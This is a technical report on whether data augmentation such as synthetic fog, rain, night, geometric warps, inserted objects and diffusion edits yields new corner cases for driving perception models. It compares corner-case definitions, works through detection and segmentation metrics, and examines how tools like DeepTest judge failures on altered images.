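# Whether data augmentation produces new corner cases for driving perception models, and how to measure it

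## What counts as a corner case for a driving perception model

A driving perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, here mostly camera images, into a description of where the vehicles and people are, which surface is road, and where the lanes run. The rest of the driving system plans its path from that description, so it cannot plan around a pedestrian the model has missed. Engineers call an input a corner case if it matters for driving and the model fails, or is likely to fail, on it. The term comes from hardware and software testing, where it means a rare combination of input parameters.

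Collecting corner cases on the road is slow. To build *CODA*, a dataset of hazardous and unusual road objects, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched one collection of a million recorded scenes and kept 1,057, about one in a thousand. Data augmentation could supply corner cases with less effort. Researchers add fog to a recorded image, darken it or warp it, then run the model on the altered copy. Whether a failure on that copy is a new corner case depends on what "corner case" and "new" mean, and researchers use both terms in several ways.

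### One street, three tasks

A camera behind a car's windshield might record a city street where three cars are parked along the right-hand kerb, each partly covering the next. A pedestrian is stepping into the road just beyond them.

In object detection, the model outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A scene with three cars and a pedestrian should produce four boxes. In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class to every pixel, including road, pavement and sky. The output doesn't distinguish one car from another, so the three cars merge into one patch of "car" pixels. Instance segmentation gives each car its own class, box and pixel mask. Labelling images for this kind of work is slow. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) published 5,000 finely labelled street images in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*,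 and each took more than an hour and a half to label and check.

The scores for all these tasks start from intersection over union (IoU), a measure of overlap. Count the pixels that the model and the human label both assign to the pedestrian (true positives, TP), those that only the model assigns (false positives, FP) and those that only the label assigns (false negatives, FN). Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

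Suppose the pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900, of which 700 lie on the pedestrian. That gives 700 true positives, 200 false positives and 300 false negatives, so the IoU is 700/1,200, or about 0.58. For boxes, the areas of the rectangles replace the pixel counts.

Researchers usually evaluate semantic segmentation with mean IoU (mIoU). They add up the pixel counts for each class over the whole test set, compute one IoU per class and average the results. Large objects therefore dominate the score for their class. If the test set contains one nearby pedestrian of 20,000 pixels and one distant pedestrian of 200, a model that segments the near one perfectly and misses the far one still scores 0.99 for the class. Cordts and colleagues added a second score that gives the pixels of small objects more weight, but plain mIoU remains the common metric.

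Object detection uses mean average precision (mAP). *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) follows the standard procedure, which matches predicted boxes to true boxes by IoU, ranks the predictions by confidence, and calculates precision and recall after each one. Suppose a test set contains two pedestrians and the detector outputs three pedestrian boxes, one correct at confidence 0.9, one around a litter bin at 0.7, and another correct at 0.4. Going down the list, precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) is 1, 0.5 and 0.67, and recall (the share of pedestrians found so far) is 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.83 after the usual smoothing, which gives each recall level the best precision at that level or beyond. mAP is the mean of average precision over classes.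 mAP@50 counts a match when IoU is at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages the result over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so gives tighter boxes a higher score.

### Altered images in training and in testing

"Augmentation" can mean adding altered images and their labels to the training set, so that they affect the network's weights, or using altered images to test a trained network, whose weights stay fixed.

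*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) altered inputs until several networks built for the same task disagreed, so the team did not have to label the inputs. One of the networks steers directly from camera images, so it is not strictly a perception model. It correctly turned left on a recorded image but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. The team then retrained networks on the generated inputs, which raised classification accuracy by up to 3%.

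Other projects use altered images only for training or only for testing. *MonoPlace3D* (2025) uses them to train a detector on rare layouts. Its placement model learns where vehicles usually stand in a street scene, then puts new ones in the least likely positions. The only evidence that this helps with corner cases is a set of example pictures. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses altered images for testing. It edits hazards into recorded scenes and compares the path that a driving planner predicts before and after the edit, over 3,181 pairs.

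It is easy to train and test a model on the same alteration. Once a model has trained on fog-filtered images, a test with the same filter mostly measures how well the model has learned the filter.

### Any wrong output

In a literature review published in *AI Perspectives & Advances*, Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick (2024) found no commonly accepted definition of a corner case in machine learning. They sorted existing definitions into four groups, by whether they emphasise erroneous behaviour, relevance to the task, anomaly and novelty, or value for further training.

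The simplest definition makes a corner case of any input on which the model's output is wrong. Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, compare such errors to bugs in ordinary software. For a classifier $DL$ they write the set of corner cases as

$$\{x \mid DL(x + \text{perturbation}) \neq \text{label}(x)\}$$

where the perturbation is small but not zero. This is wider than "any wrong output". Besides the images that the classifier gets wrong, it takes in images that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after a tiny change, because they lie close to the boundary between two classes.

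Anyone with labels can check an error, but for boxes and masks someone must first decide how much overlap is enough. In *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at an IoU of 0.5, sort weaker matches by type of failure, and say the threshold can be chosen freely.

The more serious problem is that all errors count equally. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image. No system predicted it, but it hardly ever matters for driving. The same is true of a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path. The paper therefore defines a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern driving system cannot predict.

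### A loss weighted by relevance

Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick turn relevance into a number. In their definition, a corner case is a relevant sample $x$ for which

$$\min_{\hat{y}} \int w(x, y, c_{task})\; l(y, \hat{y})\; p(y \mid x)\, dy \;>\; \tau$$

Here $y$ is a possible true answer, $\hat{y}$ a prediction, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability of each true answer given the image. The loss $l$ is the penalty for predicting $\hat{y}$ when $y$ is true. The weight $w$ depends on the image, the true answer and the task context $c_{task}$, for example the class of the object or its distance from the car. The integral averages the weighted penalty over the possible truths, the minimum selects the prediction with the lowest average, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the user sets. (The article prints "arg min", which would return the prediction itself; its wording calls for the loss.)

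The weight given to an error can determine whether an image is a corner case. For example, fog covers the lane ahead, and the probability that a pedestrian stands there is 0.3. Before weighting, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. The image is a corner case if the minimum expected loss exceeds 0.5. With all weights at 1, the expected loss is 0.3 for predicting "nobody" and 0.7 for predicting "pedestrian". The minimum is 0.3, so the image is not a corner case. If a missed pedestrian at close range has a weight of 10 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, the expected loss of predicting "nobody" rises to 3. The minimum is then 0.7, which makes the image a corner case. If the same doubtful shape were on a footpath 150 metres away, with a weight of 0.2, the minimum would drop to 0.06.

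As written, the formula contains no trained model. It uses the best possible prediction, so it measures how hard the image is for any predictor. Applying the definition, however, requires a model. In testing, according to the article, the corner cases are the relevant samples on which the model has a high loss, and on the road a model has to estimate $p(y \mid x)$.

Which cases count as corner cases then depends on the choice of weight. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, propose one for segmentation that weights each wrong pixel before it enters the IoU. In their toy example, the same imperfect overlap always has an ordinary IoU of 0.47. If the object is a person, the weighted score falls from 0.46 to 0.37 as the person comes closer, while the same errors on vegetation lower the score less. Their full method also accounts for crowding, unusual positions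 and time to collision. These criteria are all sensible, but another engineer could weigh them differently and get a different list of corner cases from the same images and model.

### What the training data leave out

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to that ambiguity, and also to the dependence on a specific model. Their definition refers to the training data alone. A new image $x$ with label $y$ is a corner case if and only if

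$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the images and labels seen in training. They distinguish two ways in which this can come about. In a semantic corner case an unknown object appears in an otherwise familiar picture, such as a bear on an ordinary street. The label has almost no probability, $P_D(y) \approx 0$, and neither does the patch of image that shows the bear, while the image as a whole remains plausible, $P_D(x) > 0$. In a co-variate corner case the contents are familiar and the appearance has changed, as in fog or at night: $P_D(x) \approx 0$ and $P_D(y) > 0$. A bear in fog would be both.

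A training set is finite, and almost no new photograph is already in it, so counting exact matches would make nearly every new image a corner case. Applying the "≈ 0" condition therefore requires first smoothing the training set into a density, for instance by measuring how far a new image lies from its nearest neighbours, and then choosing a cutoff, which is as much a matter of choice as $\tau$.

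An older scheme sorts corner cases by what a person would find odd about them. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, describe five levels:

- pixel: overexposure, dead pixels
- domain: snow, or a country that drives on the left
- object: a wild animal in the street
- scene: known objects in odd places or numbers, such as a fallen tree or a demonstration
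- scenario: events that unfold over several frames, such as a person stepping out from behind a trailer

Schmidt and colleagues assign the pixel and domain levels to covariate cases and the object and scene levels to semantic ones. The scenario level fits this division only partly, because a single image may not show what makes a scenario dangerous. They also find the scheme contradictory because it lists traffic jams as anomalies, although the conditionally automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. The levels are still used, but Luo and colleagues find that classifying cases by object or appearance is not enough for testing planners, because a planner may need to stop for, yield to or drive around the same vehicle, depending on its position.

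### Two foggy images

Suppose a model trained only on clear-weather images is tested on two images with equally dense fog. In one, the model misses a pedestrian in a dark coat ten metres ahead. In the other, it detects a pedestrian in a reflective jacket in the same place with high confidence. The table also includes two variants of the miss. Assuming the test images are labelled, the middle column is the model's actual loss multiplied by the weight. The weights and the threshold come from the calculation above.

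| Foggy image | Output is wrong | Weighted loss exceeds threshold | Nearly absent from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at 10 m, no fog in training | yes | yes | yes |
| Missed on a footpath at 150 m, no fog in training | yes | no | yes |
| Missed at 10 m, dense fog common in training | yes | yes | no |
| Found at 10 m, no fog in training | no | no | yes |

All three definitions agree only on the first row. The third row is a problem for the training-data definition. The model overlooks a person directly ahead, yet the image doesn't count as a corner case because fog was common in training. In the last row, an image that caused the model no trouble does count as a corner case under the same definition. Schmidt and colleagues accept this and call such a case less critical. In their trials, light fog was hard to tell from clear weather and barely harmed segmentation.

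The values in the middle column depend on how $p(y \mid x)$ is estimated. Suppose we use the model's own probabilities, and the model correctly reports the second pedestrian but with a probability of only 0.4. The lowest expected loss is then 0.6, which makes a correctly handled image a corner case. That seems right, since the model came close to failing. Now suppose the model gives the pedestrian in the dark coat a probability of 0.01. The lowest expected loss is then 0.1, far below the threshold, so without labels the worst failure counts as a common sample.

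Whether an image is a corner case therefore depends on the model or its training data, and can change over time. When a corner case is defined as an error, it depends on which model is tested. Two networks trained on the same images share all their corner cases under the training-data definition, even if only one of them misses the pedestrian. Zhou and Beyerer (2023), in *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving*, likewise analyse corner cases in relation to the network's performance and the data available during development. For Schmidt and colleagues, a kind of weather stops being a corner case once it is in the training set, and they name augmentation as one way to add it. For Heidecker, Bieshaar and Sick, a sample becomes a common one when it is no longer relevant and uncertain, or when more examples like it would no longer improve the model.

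Even a fixed dataset of corner cases can depend on a model. CODA's written criteria are risk and novelty, and they don't mention any network. But in the automatic part of their search, Li and colleagues discarded every candidate that an existing detector already recognised as a common object. A better detector would presumably have left fewer candidates.

For testing, the most useful definition of a corner case is an input that matters for driving and on which a given model fails or is likely to fail. Under this definition, an input's absence from the training data is a reason to expect failure, and testing shows whether the model fails.

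### What "new" can mean

A claim that augmentation produced new corner cases can refer to a new failure, a new condition or a new cause.

A new failure occurs when a model handles a particular object correctly in the original image but wrongly in the augmented copy. The darker image that made the network steer into the guardrail is an example, although it involves a steering decision rather than an object. Identifying a new failure requires both images and the correct answer, but no knowledge of the training set. In this report, "new corner case" means a new failure unless otherwise stated.

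A new condition is one that the training data lack. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow when they recorded Cityscapes, because they thought such weather needed its own datasets. A street image with synthetic snow is therefore new to a model trained only on Cityscapes, even if the model labels every pixel correctly. Conversely, a model can show a new failure on a slightly darker image even though the training set covers that brightness well. Objects can also be new to a model. Li and colleagues distinguish classes that common driving datasets leave out, such as dogs, from odd examples of familiar classes, such as an unusual cyclist. Fog, darkness and warping add no unknown object to a scene, so the new conditions they create are co-variate. Adding an unknown object, such as a bear, requires an edit that inserts it.

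A new cause is a weakness of the model that no original image had revealed. Failure counts are most misleading when the aim is to find new causes. Pei and colleagues warn that searching only for differences in behaviour might turn up "different manifestations of the same underlying root cause". A model might find 400 pedestrians in the original images but miss them in the fogged copies because their coats hardly stand out from the background. If it already missed other pedestrians in the original dusk images for that reason, the fog has produced 400 new failures but no new cause. By contrast, a single mirrored image might show that a model finds the edge of the road only when the kerb is on the right, a weakness that recordings from a country with right-hand traffic were unlikely to reveal.

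The number of failures on augmented images is evidence only of new failures. A claim that a condition is new requires checking the training set. To show that a cause is new, researchers have to diagnose the failure and then search the original images for another failure with the same explanation. The result depends on how many originals are available, because a weakness that does not show in 500 of them may well show in 5,000.

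## How augmentation changes lighting, weather and geometry

Augmentation saves labelling work because the altered copy can reuse the original image's labels. The labels stay correct only if the copy shows the same objects in the same places, or if a program moves the labels with the pixels. Otherwise a correct output counts as an error, and the mislabelled image looks like a new corner case.

### Brightness, contrast and night

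A digital image usually holds three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The simplest lighting changes apply the same formula to every number:

$$I'(x) = a\,I(x) + b$$

Adding $b$ to every pixel value changes the brightness, and multiplying by $a$ changes the contrast. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest to test networks that steer from camera images. It adds between 10 and 100 to the pixel values or multiplies them by 1.2 to 3. These changes don't move any pixels, so every bounding box and mask still fits its object.

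Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat with a grey value of 40 stands in front of a wall with a value of 80. Adding 50 to both values gives 90 and 130, so the contrast that makes the outline visible is still 40. Halving them gives 20 and 40, which reduces the contrast to 20. The worst losses happen at the ends of the scale. If a white van has a value of 190 and the sky behind it 230, adding 100 pushes both past the limit, and the program stores them as 255. No model can then recover the edge between van and sky from that image. Weak edges also matter on real roads. Tian and colleagues list a fatal Tesla crash, reported in 2016, in which the camera failed to pick out a white truck against a bright sky.

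Neither operation turns a daytime image into a realistic night image. Darkening a daytime image keeps the sun's shadows and dims the whole street by the same rule. At night, the light comes from lamps, windows and headlights and varies from one metre to the next. *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports that real night images are underexposed in some places, overexposed in others, and often blurred by motion.

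Darkening a daytime image also leaves it with too little noise for a night scene. The number of photons that reach a pixel fluctuates by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day therefore has noise of about 100 photons, or 1%, while one that collects 100 at night has noise of about 10, or 10%. Dividing the daytime value by 100 also divides the noise by 100, so the noise stays at 1% of the signal.

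Tzevelekakis and colleagues simulate night more closely by rebuilding the scene in three dimensions from a single daytime image. Neural networks estimate the distance, orientation and material of each surface, and another network finds unlit light sources in 16 categories, such as the front lights of vehicles. The program removes the sun and switches lamps on at random, giving both headlights of a car the same settings. It uses lamp colours measured from real lamps, then traces the light through the scene to render the image. Each stage can introduce errors. A reconstruction from one viewpoint contains false surfaces that cast false shadows, which the program tries to remove. The team also found no outdoor data for training the material network, so they used one trained on indoor data.

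*NPSim* (2025) uses the same method with 21 types of light source and reuses the daytime labels. This avoids the hard work of labelling dark images by hand, but a label may mark a pedestrian in complete darkness.

### Fog

Fog dims the light that travels from an object to the camera and adds light of its own. The standard formula for daytime fog is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

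where $J$ is the pixel value in clear weather, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object in metres, and $t$ the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the density. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, which works out at $2.996/\beta$, and they speak of fog when visibility is below one kilometre.

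The table applies the formula to the pedestrian and the wall, now 50 metres away, with a fog brightness of 210.

| β per metre | Visibility | t at 50 m | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | – | 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.78 | 78 | 109 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.61 | 107 | 131 | 24 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.37 | 147 | 162 | 15 |

At any one distance, fog is a contrast change followed by a brightness change, with $a = t$ and $b = A(1-t)$. It looks like fog because $t$ varies with distance from pixel to pixel. In the densest fog of the table, the same pedestrian at 10 metres would keep a difference of 33. A program without a depth map, which gives the distance at every pixel, can only apply the same haze to the near kerb and the far end of the street. DeepTest's fog has this weakness because it comes from a set of Photoshop filters.

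Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the formula to make Foggy Cityscapes, which many later projects have reused. Cityscapes includes distance estimates from a stereo camera, but they contain large holes and gross errors. To repair them, the team first discarded estimates at pixels whose colours did not match between the left and right images. They then divided each picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treated each patch as a flat surface. They fitted a plane to each patch where at least 60% of the pixels had valid distances, and gave every other patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter smoothed $t$ without blurring it across the edges of objects.

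Even with accurate distances, most Cityscapes images are poorly suited to synthetic fog, because a sunny street with sharp shadows does not look foggy under a layer of grey. From 3,475 finely labelled images, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected the 550 that had an overcast sky and in which the pixel that set the fog's brightness belonged to the sky. They also added fog to 20,000 coarsely labelled images without applying these criteria. They rendered the dataset at five densities, with $\beta$ at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06.

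The foggy copies keep the labels of the clear images, even for objects that the fog has hidden. At the highest density, only 0.25% of the light from a pedestrian 100 metres away reaches the camera. At that distance, a difference of 40 grey levels shrinks to 0.1, which disappears when the program rounds pixel values to whole numbers.

### Rain and snow

Most raindrops are too far away to fill a pixel. At 50 millimetres of rain an hour, only 1.24% of them do, as Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*. The remaining drops dim the scene together, so the rendering starts with a fog-like layer in which

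$$t = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d}$$

with the rainfall $R$ in millimetres an hour and $d$ in kilometres. At 100 millimetres an hour, $t$ at 50 metres is about 0.71, which is comparable to fog with a $\beta$ of 0.007.

The program draws the larger drops one by one. A simulator computes where each drop starts and ends during the exposure, given the car's speed. The program then picks a suitable streak from a library, stretches it to fit, and blurs it if the drop is out of focus. A drop gathers light from a 165-degree field of view, much wider than the camera's, so the program has to estimate the surroundings outside the picture to work out the drop's brightness. The labels stay the same. The streaks cover small objects and add edges that belong to no object.

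Rain simulated this way leaves the road dry. Tremblay and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network alters images while a second is trained to tell the altered images from real ones. They trained it on clear and rainy photographs of different streets. It produced wet roads and heavy skies, but it also added the reflection of a pole to a street that had no pole. It blurred the entire picture, apparently because the rainy training photographs had drops on the lens, and the amount of rain could not be controlled. The 67 people who rated the images still found the GAN's rain more realistic than the simulated rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the GAN's images scored 0.68, the simulated ones 0.44 and real photographs 0.77. People can evidently find an image convincing without noticing its impossible geometry, so realism ratings are weak evidence that an image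 is a fair test of a perception model.

A more recent system, described in *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026), draws the wet road without a GAN. It adds reflections, puddles, fog and rain streaks, in that order. To make the reflections, it uses the highest row of ground pixels as a mirror line, flips the image above it downwards, and blurs the result. It uses random noise to give the puddles irregular shapes, and draws the streaks in ten layers for different distances.

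When Tijink and colleagues added these effects one at a time, reflections lowered segmentation scores more than any other step, and puddles lowered them slightly further. A likely reason is that a reflected car puts the colours and edges of a car on pixels labelled "road". Using SegFormer, a segmentation network, to identify the ground pixels complicates the test, because SegFormer is also one of the networks tested. If it mistakes a wall for road, the augmentation puts water on the wall.

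Simulating snow also requires changing the ground. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) describes a two-stage method for construction sites that would work equally well for streets. A text-guided image editor first adds the grey sky, the frost and the snow on the ground. A second program then overlays snowflakes in three layers, for the far, middle and near distance.

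Severity means something different for rain and snow in this dataset. Heavy-rain images add a denser overlay to the finished light-rain image, so the scene underneath stays the same. Light and heavy snow use the same overlay but come from separate edits of the scene, so objects can differ between them. Snow on the ground can also cover kerbs and lane markings that the labels still include.

### Moving the pixels

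DeepTest's geometric changes are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight. They multiply a pixel's coordinates by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = M \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices for translation, scaling, shear and rotation are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} s_x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_y & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & k_x & 0 \\ k_y & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta & 0 \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

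Here $t_x$ and $t_y$ are shifts in pixels, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are scale factors, $k_x$ and $k_y$ are shear factors, and $\theta$ is the rotation angle. The rotation turns the image about its origin, which most software puts in the top left corner. To rotate about the centre, a program shifts the centre to the origin, rotates the image, and shifts it back. Tian and colleagues used shifts of 10 to 100 pixels, scale factors from 1.5 to 6, and rotations of 3 to 30 degrees. These changes remove cues of position, size and posture, such as the road filling the bottom of the image and pedestrians standing upright.

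The labels must go through the same matrix. If the image moves 100 pixels to the right, so does every box, and any box that leaves the frame must be removed. Rotation is harder because a bounding box must stay parallel to the edges of the image. The usual method rotates the box's four corners and draws a new upright box around them. If a pedestrian's box is 60 pixels wide and 180 high, rotating the image by 10 degrees produces a new box of 90 by 188 pixels, with an area 57% larger. But if the pedestrian's outline is roughly an ellipse, the tightest box around the rotated figure is only 67 by 178 pixels. A detector that predicts exactly this tighter box reaches an IoU of 0.70 with the label, so its correct prediction passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.75. Where the dataset has masks, rotating the mask and drawing a new box around it avoids the problem.

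Tian and colleagues use affine changes to imitate other camera positions, but shifting an image isn't the same as shifting a camera. In a simple pinhole camera, an object at depth $z$ and sideways position $x$ appears in column

$$u = f\,\frac{x}{z} + c$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $c$ the central column. If the camera moves sideways by half a metre and $f$ is 1,000, an object 10 metres away moves by 50 pixels, one at 50 metres by 10, and one at 500 metres by a single pixel. A shifted image moves all three by the same amount. A real camera would also see a little further behind the parked cars and might catch sight of a pedestrian about to step out, while the shifted image contains nothing that the original did not.

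A shifted image is closer to what a turned camera would record. Turning this camera by 3 degrees moves objects near the image centre by about 52 pixels, whatever their distance. A rotated image matches what a camera would record after rolling about its viewing axis, as when its mount works loose.

For detectors that estimate 3D boxes, every way of correcting the labels after augmentation has a drawback. *MonoPlace3D* notes generally that flat-image augmentations break the geometry. For example, enlarging an image by a factor of 1.5 makes a car 30 metres away look as if it were at 20. Dividing all distances by 1.5 would match the car's new size, but would also shorten a 4.5-metre car to 3 metres along the line of sight. The alternative is to record a longer focal length for the altered image, which helps only if the detector takes the focal length as an input.

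### Inserted objects

Inserting an object creates a new label, and the program that draws the object can record exactly which pixels it covers. In *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025) add virtual pedestrians to Cityscapes this way. They map the free ground from stereo distances, choose a spot where the pedestrian will not collide with anything, and render it with the original camera's settings.

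The added pedestrians are then in the right place but under the wrong light. A GAN can match the lighting, but when Savkin and colleagues used an ordinary one, it erased the pedestrians while the labels still listed them. The discriminator could easily detect the added figures, so the generator's easiest way to get images past it was to paint over them. They solved this by training two discriminators, one that receives only pedestrian pixels and another that receives only the rest. This penalises pedestrians that look unrealistic without penalising their presence.

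An added car's size must also match its position in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high should appear 30 pixels high at a distance of 50 metres. If a program draws it 60 pixels high at the same spot on the road, it will look the size of a car 25 metres away. *MonoPlace3D* therefore chooses the car's position, size and direction together. It renders the car and its shadow, uses an image generator to make the car look realistic, and pastes both into the street image.

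Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to video from six cameras in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*. They place a 3D model of an object inside a chosen box and render it for every camera. A video generator then produces the final pictures from these renderings and from maps of the background's depth, surfaces and edges. The box also serves as the object's label.

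An inserted object is not in the original image, so a model that misses it has not lost a detection it made before. The insertion can still cause new failures on nearby objects, for instance by covering half of a parked car.

### Images edited by generative models

GANs need a collection of example images and a separate round of training for each kind of weather, as Mas'udi, in *DILLEMA*, a master's thesis, points out. The thesis and the later paper by Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), also called *DILLEMA*, replace this training with general-purpose models that take instructions in words. The final image comes from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a text emerges. The pipeline has five steps:

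1. A captioning model describes the original image, for example as a road with two cars in cloudy weather.
2. A language model receives the caption and the task, and lists what may change without affecting the labels. For segmentation the weather may change, but the cars must stay.
3. The language model suggests alternatives, such as snow or a sunset.
4. It writes a new caption and adjusts the rest of the sentence where necessary, so that a change from tundra to desert doesn't leave a desert covered in snow.
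5. A diffusion model with an add-on called ControlNet generates a new image from the caption and from the edges of the original.

In the last step, the diffusion model receives only the caption and the edges, so it has to generate every colour and texture. It can lose objects with faint edges, such as a small figure in front of a dark hedge. The program copies the labels unchanged, including those for lost objects.

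Baresi and colleagues asked people to check 100 altered images from SHIFT, a dataset made with a driving simulator. Among the images on which the raters agreed, roads were preserved in 98.9% and vehicles in all of them. Pedestrians were preserved in only 11 of 13 images (84.6%). This sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that labelled people can disappear.

On the altered images, a segmentation network misclassified pedestrians 34 percentage points more often than on the originals. Some of that increase may be because the alterations removed pedestrians from the images. Accuracy fell most on pavements, from 97% to 38%, but the reported checks cover roads, vehicles and pedestrians, not pavements. The network had also trained on simulator images, so the diffusion model's style was new to it regardless of the weather shown. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar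 synthetic features could cause some failures, but they consider most failures genuine because people still recognised the objects.

Their second experiment, on single-object photographs, suggests that invalid images are more common among a classifier's failures than among altered images in general. In a random sample of 300 altered photographs, one no longer matched its label. Among 100 that a classifier got wrong, people accepted 82.7% as valid. These figures are hard to reconcile. The classifier failed on 53% of all altered photographs, so if 17% of those failures were invalid, about 9% of the whole set should be invalid, not one in 300. The raters may have answered different questions in the two samples. In any case, checking a random sample reveals little about how many of the failures are valid.

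Newer systems give the generator more of the original. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds it the entire driving video, including colours and textures. It trains the generator on real recordings of bad weather, each paired with an artificially cleared version, so that the generator learns to turn the cleared video back into the real one. The generated videos include tyre spray and moving windscreen wipers, which simple overlays leave out.

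With this training alone, the generator could still invent objects or alter existing ones, so Ning and colleagues added a reward for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. A segmentation model outlines these objects in the input and output videos, and the reward is the IoU between the two sets of outlines. They calculate it while the generator reproduces the video without a weather instruction, because fog or snow would hide objects from the segmentation model and lower the score even if nothing had moved. The reward raised the average IoU from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of this gain is expected, since the training maximised the same measure. The average can also be 0.69 when a pedestrian is missing, if many cars are well preserved.

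## Deciding whether an augmented image has exposed a failure

A test compares the model's output with a correct answer, but people have labelled only the original image, not the altered copy. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer for a test.

The simplest oracle is the original image's label, which stays the same when the augmentation adds fog or darkness and moves with the pixels when it shifts or rotates the image. Any output that doesn't match this label counts as an error, so every original image must be labelled.

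Metamorphic relations can work without labels, because they compare the model's two outputs with each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, explain the idea with a program that computes sines. Even a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 knows that the answer for −0.7 must be the same number with the opposite sign. In general, for a program $p$ and any input $i$,

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

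where $f_I$ is the change to the input and $f_O$ the matching change to the output. If $f_I$ darkens a street image, $f_O$ leaves the detected boxes alone. If $f_I$ mirrors the image, $f_O$ mirrors the boxes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), a study of relations that ChatGPT proposed, includes similar examples for driving perception: a brightness change should leave the detected objects much as they were, and a rotation should turn them.

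A relation of this kind tests whether a model is consistent, which is different from being correct. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) has a separate requirement for each. Accuracy must not fall after an image is altered, which takes labels to check, and predictions must not change, which can be checked without labels. In the paper's example, the image classifier ResNet50 classified three photographs and six copies with altered brightness. It was right on a third of the originals and a third of the copies, so its accuracy held, but one of its six predictions on the copies had changed. Given those numbers, that prediction must have changed from one wrong answer to another.

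### DeepTest and its tolerance

DeepTest (Tian et al., 2017) applied metamorphic relations to three driving networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth in a Udacity competition. All three output only a steering angle, so DeepTest can show that a network steered wrongly, but not whether it missed a car, a kerb or a lane marking.

The tool alters images in nine ways: by changing brightness or contrast, translating, scaling, shearing horizontally, rotating, blurring, and adding fog or rain. It can also combine several changes in one image, using a search that favours combinations with higher neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond to the inputs.

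The strictest relation would require the same steering angle before and after the alteration. It would also flag harmless differences, since a car can take slightly different lines through the same bend. Tian and colleagues therefore accept an output if

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the labelled angle for original image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the angle the network predicts for the altered copy, and $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the originals. Tian and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation, but it checks whether the network's output for the altered copy is within a tolerance of the original label, instead of comparing two outputs.

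The tolerance is wider for a less accurate network. The paper reports mean squared errors of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees of steering. With $\lambda = 5$, Rambo may be off by 12.5 degrees and Epoch by almost 18 before the error counts as a failure, so comparing their failure counts favours Epoch.

Some alterations change the correct answer. Nobody can say without looking at the picture where a car should steer after the image has turned by 30 degrees. For the seven simple alterations, Tian and colleagues therefore count errors only at settings that satisfy

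$$|MSE_{(trans,\,param)} - MSE_{org}| \le \epsilon$$

where the first term is the network's average error for one alteration at one strength. This removes settings at which the old label has probably become wrong, but it also removes settings at which the network really breaks down. If adding 100 to every pixel value made a network steer wrongly on most images, the average error would exceed the limit and none of those errors would count. The filter doesn't apply to fog, rain or the stacked alterations.

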